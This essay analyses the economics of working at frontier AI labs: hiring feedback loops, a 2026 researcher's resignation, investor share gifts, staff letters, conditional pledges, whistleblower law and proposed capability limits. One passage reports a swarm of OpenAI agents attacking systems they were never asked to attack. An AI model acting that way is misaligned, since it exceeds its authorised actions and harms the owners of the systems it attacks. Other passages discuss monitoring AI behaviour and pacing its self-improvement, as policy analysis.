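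Nefsky's own objection is that counting tiny risks condemns too much. If it makes a wealthy woman's weekly pleasure drive wrong, it also makes a frugal woman's rare drive to the woods wrong, since the two trips can produce the same emissions and equal enjoyment. The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a chatbot subscription helps fund a lab and so raises everyone's risk of death by one in a trillion. Across 8 billion people, that is 0.008 expected deaths, which at $12 million per life is a loss of $96,000, much more than most subscribers gain. Some people would accept that buying the subscription is wrong. Nefsky concludes that the duty must be imperfect, meaning that people would have some choice about when to make a sacrifice. An engineer could then take one doubtful job without doing wrong, but she couldn't excuse a whole career of such jobs that way.

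### How the rush can feed itself

How many people join AI labs may depend on how soon they expect transformative AI. If it seems ten years away, they have time to build wealth in other ways. If more people join and progress speeds up, there is less time left, and others may hurry to join too. Maresca suggests this feedback could be stronger if the rich can expect to control a disproportionate share of AI labour.

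Suppose the labs have 20,000 researchers, people expect transformative AI in ten years, and 2,000 more researchers join, a 10 percent increase. If the elasticity of progress to staff is 0.15, as in the earlier example, the ten-year window shrinks by about 1.5 percent, or 55 days. Now suppose that each 1 percent cut in the window attracts 2 percent more staff. The shorter window then brings in another 600 people, who shorten it further and bring in 180 more, then 54, with each round 30 percent as large as the one before.

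When each round is *r* times the size of the last and *r* is below 1, the total is the first round divided by 1 − *r*. Here the total is 2,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 2,857 people, and the window shrinks by 78 days instead of 55.

| Size of each round compared with the last (*r*) | Total entrants | Cost to each person at $12 per entrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,857 | $34,300 |
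| 0.5 | 4,000 | $48,000 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | $240,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With staff alone, the rush would keep growing only if a 1 percent shorter window attracted more than 6.7 percent more people, which seems implausible. Investment makes the feedback stronger because compute grows along with staff if investors respond as strongly as workers. In the earlier example, 1 percent more of both speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. Each round is then as large as the last if staff and compute both grow by 2 percent for each 1 percent cut in the window. Nobody has measured how strongly workers or investors respond, so it isn't clear which row of the table is closest to reality.

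The feedback can't continue forever, because labs eventually run short of qualified people, chips and electricity. The private gain from joining a lab also shrinks, because later entrants get fewer shares for the same pay as the prospect of powerful AI pushes up share prices. And someone who expects transformative AI in three months has little reason to take a job whose equity doesn't start to vest for six months.

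### If faster AI is good for everyone

People who want faster AI can accept most of the example but deny that each new researcher adds a one-in-a-million risk of death. If AI is safe enough and will save many lives, a new researcher may reduce everyone's risk of dying. The rush would then benefit the public, and anyone who stayed out to protect her quiet life would be leaving the work to others.

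About 60 million people die each year. If transformative AI halved that number, getting the technology 26 minutes sooner would save about 1,500 lives. Whether this outweighs the danger depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The original example put that reduction at two percentage points.

| Reduction in risk from a year's delay | Deaths from catastrophe, per entrant | Lives saved by earlier AI | Net effect |
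| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percentage points | 8,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 more deaths |
| 0.375 points | 1,500 | 1,500 | none |
| 0.2 points | 800 | 1,500 | 700 fewer deaths |
| none | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 fewer deaths |

With a reduction of 0.2 points, entering lowers the entrant's own risk by an amount worth about $1, instead of costing her $12, and the 2,000 entrants together save 1.4 million lives. Higher incomes matter much less here than lives. If AI made everyone $5,000 a year richer, getting it 26 minutes sooner would be worth about 25 cents to each person.

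The break-even point of 0.375 percentage points a year is based only on people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should demand more caution, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would only make them wait for AI's benefits. But if AI could prevent nearly all deaths, the break-even point would double to 0.75 percentage points.

Whether a person gains from faster AI development also depends on their age. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, and a 25-year-old about 0.1 percent. If AI would halve both risks, a selfish 80-year-old should want it sooner unless a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. For the 25-year-old, the threshold is 0.05 percentage points. The two could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about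 whether 2,000 more researchers would be good for them.

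## What happens when staff or investors try to hold back

An engineer who decides faster AI development is dangerous can quit, speak out, or try to persuade colleagues to stop too. A worried investor can sell his shares or give them away. Several people at frontier labs have tried one of these steps since 2024, and by late 2026 the labs were discussing limits they might all accept.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

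On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

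The next day he told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race might later "skip steps in the oversight process". He thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

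Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his warning more credible. The company listed ten weeks later, and he would have owned his first shares by then if he had stayed. But he still held OpenAI shares, so he could probably afford to leave more easily than a recruit whose only equity was at Anthropic. Because the two companies compete, those shares could even gain if customers turned away from Anthropic. This is a weak reason to doubt him, because he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

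Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July. If so, he had worked there for at most ten weeks and was about four months from vesting.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

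Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. Both choices could make sense, because losing a pretraining researcher reduces a lab's ability to build stronger models, while losing an alignment researcher reduces its ability to make them safe.

### What the resignation changed

Coxon's departure can have slowed AI development only slightly. In the earlier example, a lab with 3,000 researchers loses about 26 minutes of progress a year when one leaves, or 13 if other hires make up for half the loss. His departure did reduce the labs' combined staff, unlike his earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic.

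Coxon's posts got far more attention than earlier resignations had. According to paddo, the first had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024. Paddo thinks it spread because people still working at the labs confirmed what Coxon said. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders introduced one that month, but he was already working on it before Coxon resigned, and it has not become law.

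Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. A day earlier he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. The essay gives two other reasons for his change of mind, although the timing suggests a connection to Coxon. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they hadn't been asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

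Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei's plan lets companies keep training models if they take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had alarmed the public without telling anyone what to do. His mention of a ban partly answers that complaint, but it is advice for governments and doesn't help an engineer decide whether to leave as he did.

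Investors don't seem to have been put off, since Anthropic later held the largest public offering ever. The effect on recruitment is harder to see because only Anthropic can compare applications, rejected offers and resignations before and after 8 September.

### Investors and founders who give their shares away

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. When the company listed, he told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down (excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). In early 2025, the couple had moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman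 declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer took no money away from Anthropic, which keeps the couple's original investment whoever owns the shares. But Moskovitz can now call for a slowdown without losing money if one happens.

Moskovitz's money mattered most when he first invested and helped to get Anthropic started, because a new company with an untested plan has few possible backers. By the time Anthropic listed, it could raise more than $80 billion from the public without him. Investors who care about safety therefore have the most influence before they know how a lab will behave. They could use that influence to negotiate terms in advance, such as a right to block the release of a model that fails agreed tests.

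The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent of their equity may not reduce their incentive to create it. Suppose a founder holds $10 billion in shares and an early release would raise their value by 1 percent, or $100 million. She would keep $20 million and charities would get $80 million. If *w* is how much she values a dollar for charity compared with a dollar for herself, the release is worth

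$20 million + *w* × $80 million

to her. If she doesn't care about the charities at all, the pledge cuts her incentive by four fifths. If she values both equally, it has no effect. Someone who will still have $2 billion probably gets little from another million, so *w* could well be above 1, and she would then have as much reason to hurry as an owner who kept everything.

Charities that hold shares or expect to receive them also have a stake in the share price. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. If lab shares pay for much of that work in future, the people best placed to criticise a lab will need it to do well financially. A donor can avoid this conflict by selling the shares and giving cash.

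Still, large gifts could pay for safety research that nobody else would fund. The founders' promises to give away four fifths of their wealth also make it less likely that they are racing to escape an underclass, since people with that fear would probably keep more of the money to protect themselves.

### Letters from staff

People who want to stay in their jobs can sign a letter instead. In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees asked for a "right to warn" that would protect critics, and six of them signed anonymously. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it that month but signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

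The largest staff letter about the pace of development, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the first signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signers later reached 1,171. The signers warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down the whole frontier.

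The signers risked little. None of them promised to resign, refuse a task or sell shares, and many were bosses, including Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee has little to fear from signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. In 2023, by contrast, 747 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when they demanded Altman's return, and he was back within two days.

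Even a letter that is easy to sign can be useful if people don't know what their rivals want. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and everyone knows that the others do. An OpenAI researcher who privately favours a slowdown may assume that nobody at Anthropic would support one. After the letter, she knows that hundreds of people at other labs at least want the option.

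Some of what the signers asked for has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. He also credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could help people check whether a slowdown was happening, but neither is a way to slow development. The letter may have had little to do with either, since dangerous incidents over the summer gave governments and labs their own reasons to act.

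Recruits can also pressure the labs they turned down by telling them which responsible practice at another lab won them over, as Amodei asks Anthropic's new hires to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. Recruits give up almost nothing by doing this, and it can't slow development directly because they still go to work at a frontier lab.

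### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

People who sign a conditional pledge commit to more than people who sign a letter, but they are protected from acting alone. Each promises to stop work, but only if a certain number of others make the same promise.

Suppose 100 leading researchers could each stop capabilities work for six months. A researcher who stopped would lose $500,000 in pay and equity, but would lower the risk from AI by an amount worth $10,000 to each of the 100, including herself. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

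| Number who stop | Result for each who stops | Result for each who keeps working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $490,000 loss | $10,000 gain |
| 50 | zero | $500,000 gain |
| 60 | $100,000 gain | $600,000 gain |
| 100 | $500,000 gain | nobody is left |

Nobody would stop alone, but suppose the pledge takes effect only once 60 researchers have signed. If only 40 sign, they lose nothing, because the pledge doesn't take effect. If 59 have signed, the next researcher gains $100,000 by signing, because her signature commits all 60 to stopping.

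Even with the pledge, each researcher would rather be one of the 40 who keep working, so people may wait for someone else to provide the sixtieth signature. Requiring all 100 to sign solves this, but then a single refusal blocks the pledge.

Signers might also break their promise. Once 60 people have stopped, any one of them would be $490,000 better off going back to work. To discourage this, each signer could put down a deposit larger than that and lose it if she returned early. Many researchers don't have that much cash, but an organiser could accept vested shares instead.

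Replacement hires do more damage to a pledge. If the labs replace half of the lost work by hiring others, each person who stops benefits each researcher by only $5,000. Each signer then loses $200,000 if 60 people stop, and only breaks even if all 100 do. A pledge therefore works best among people a lab can't replace within six months.

The organisers may also not know how many signatures they need. A lab might delay its next model if it lost 80 researchers but carry on as planned if it lost 60. Suppose the $600,000 benefit comes only if the labs delay. A signer would then expect to lose money unless she was more than 83 percent sure that 60 people were enough.

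The pledge also doesn't help much if the 60 signers all work at two labs and the other 40 researchers work at a third. The third lab would take the lead, and it might be the least careful. The organisers could require 60 percent of the researchers at each lab to sign, but the most reckless lab could then block the pledge by keeping its own people from signing. That would be harder if a trusted outsider collected the names and revealed them only once there were enough.

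### Legal protection for people who speak out

Employees risk less by reporting danger if the law stops their lab from punishing them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must also give staff a way to report problems internally and anonymously.

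The law would probably not have protected Coxon. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but he worked on pretraining. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but he posted publicly on X. It also requires reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific danger or breaking the law, whereas he was mostly worried about what the race would lead to.

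Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report serious risks to the government or their employer. Under older law, companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting suspected securities violations to the US financial regulator. Now that Anthropic is listed, a 2002 law also protects its staff if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. That law might cover reports that a company knowingly misled investors about the dangers of its models, but it would not cover reports that a company told investors the truth and raced ahead anyway.

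In 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity because of bad publicity, before California had any such law. A law is more reliable because it doesn't depend on press coverage. But the protections don't cover the unvested shares that employees give up by resigning. With these protections, warning people about a lab costs an employee less than leaving it. They could therefore strengthen restraint, but they don't reduce the flow of people into the labs.

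### Shared limits between labs

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on capability limits for their models. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

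Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also takes better methods into account.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models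 learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He argued that labs could game a limit on loss, and that it would lead them to do more reinforcement learning instead. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

An agreement would make it easier for each lab to hold back. OpenAI says that its pause in September had "a real competitive cost", but a lab that slows down along with its rivals need not fall behind them. A shared limit could therefore succeed even though Anthropic's promise to pause on its own did not last.

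The limit would not stop people from wanting to get rich at a lab. Altman and Brockman don't intend to end the competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Labs would still pay in equity, and engineers would still have reason to take it. But the effect of their work could change. Suppose a lab could build its next model by March but can't show until December that it is able to monitor such a model. An extra pretraining researcher might make the model ready 26 minutes sooner, but it would still have to wait until December. An extra researcher working on monitoring could bring the December date forward. The lab therefore has a commercial reason to hire people for safety while the limit holds.

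Owners would also gain if the limit were loosened or if a weak test counted as proof of safety, so the people who judge the evidence should not own shares in the lab. Embedded evaluators could fill this role if the lab can't dismiss them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. A leader may well want to freeze everyone's position, but a limit on capability would let the others catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait. The labs would then start level each time the limit rose, which could make the next stretch of the race closer.

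Labs may not be able to make such an agreement without the government. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need official support. Legislation could also bind a lab that refused to join. His second essay proposes a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

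How much a shared limit could achieve depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he therefore calls for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, which might leave them far less time than he thinks they need.
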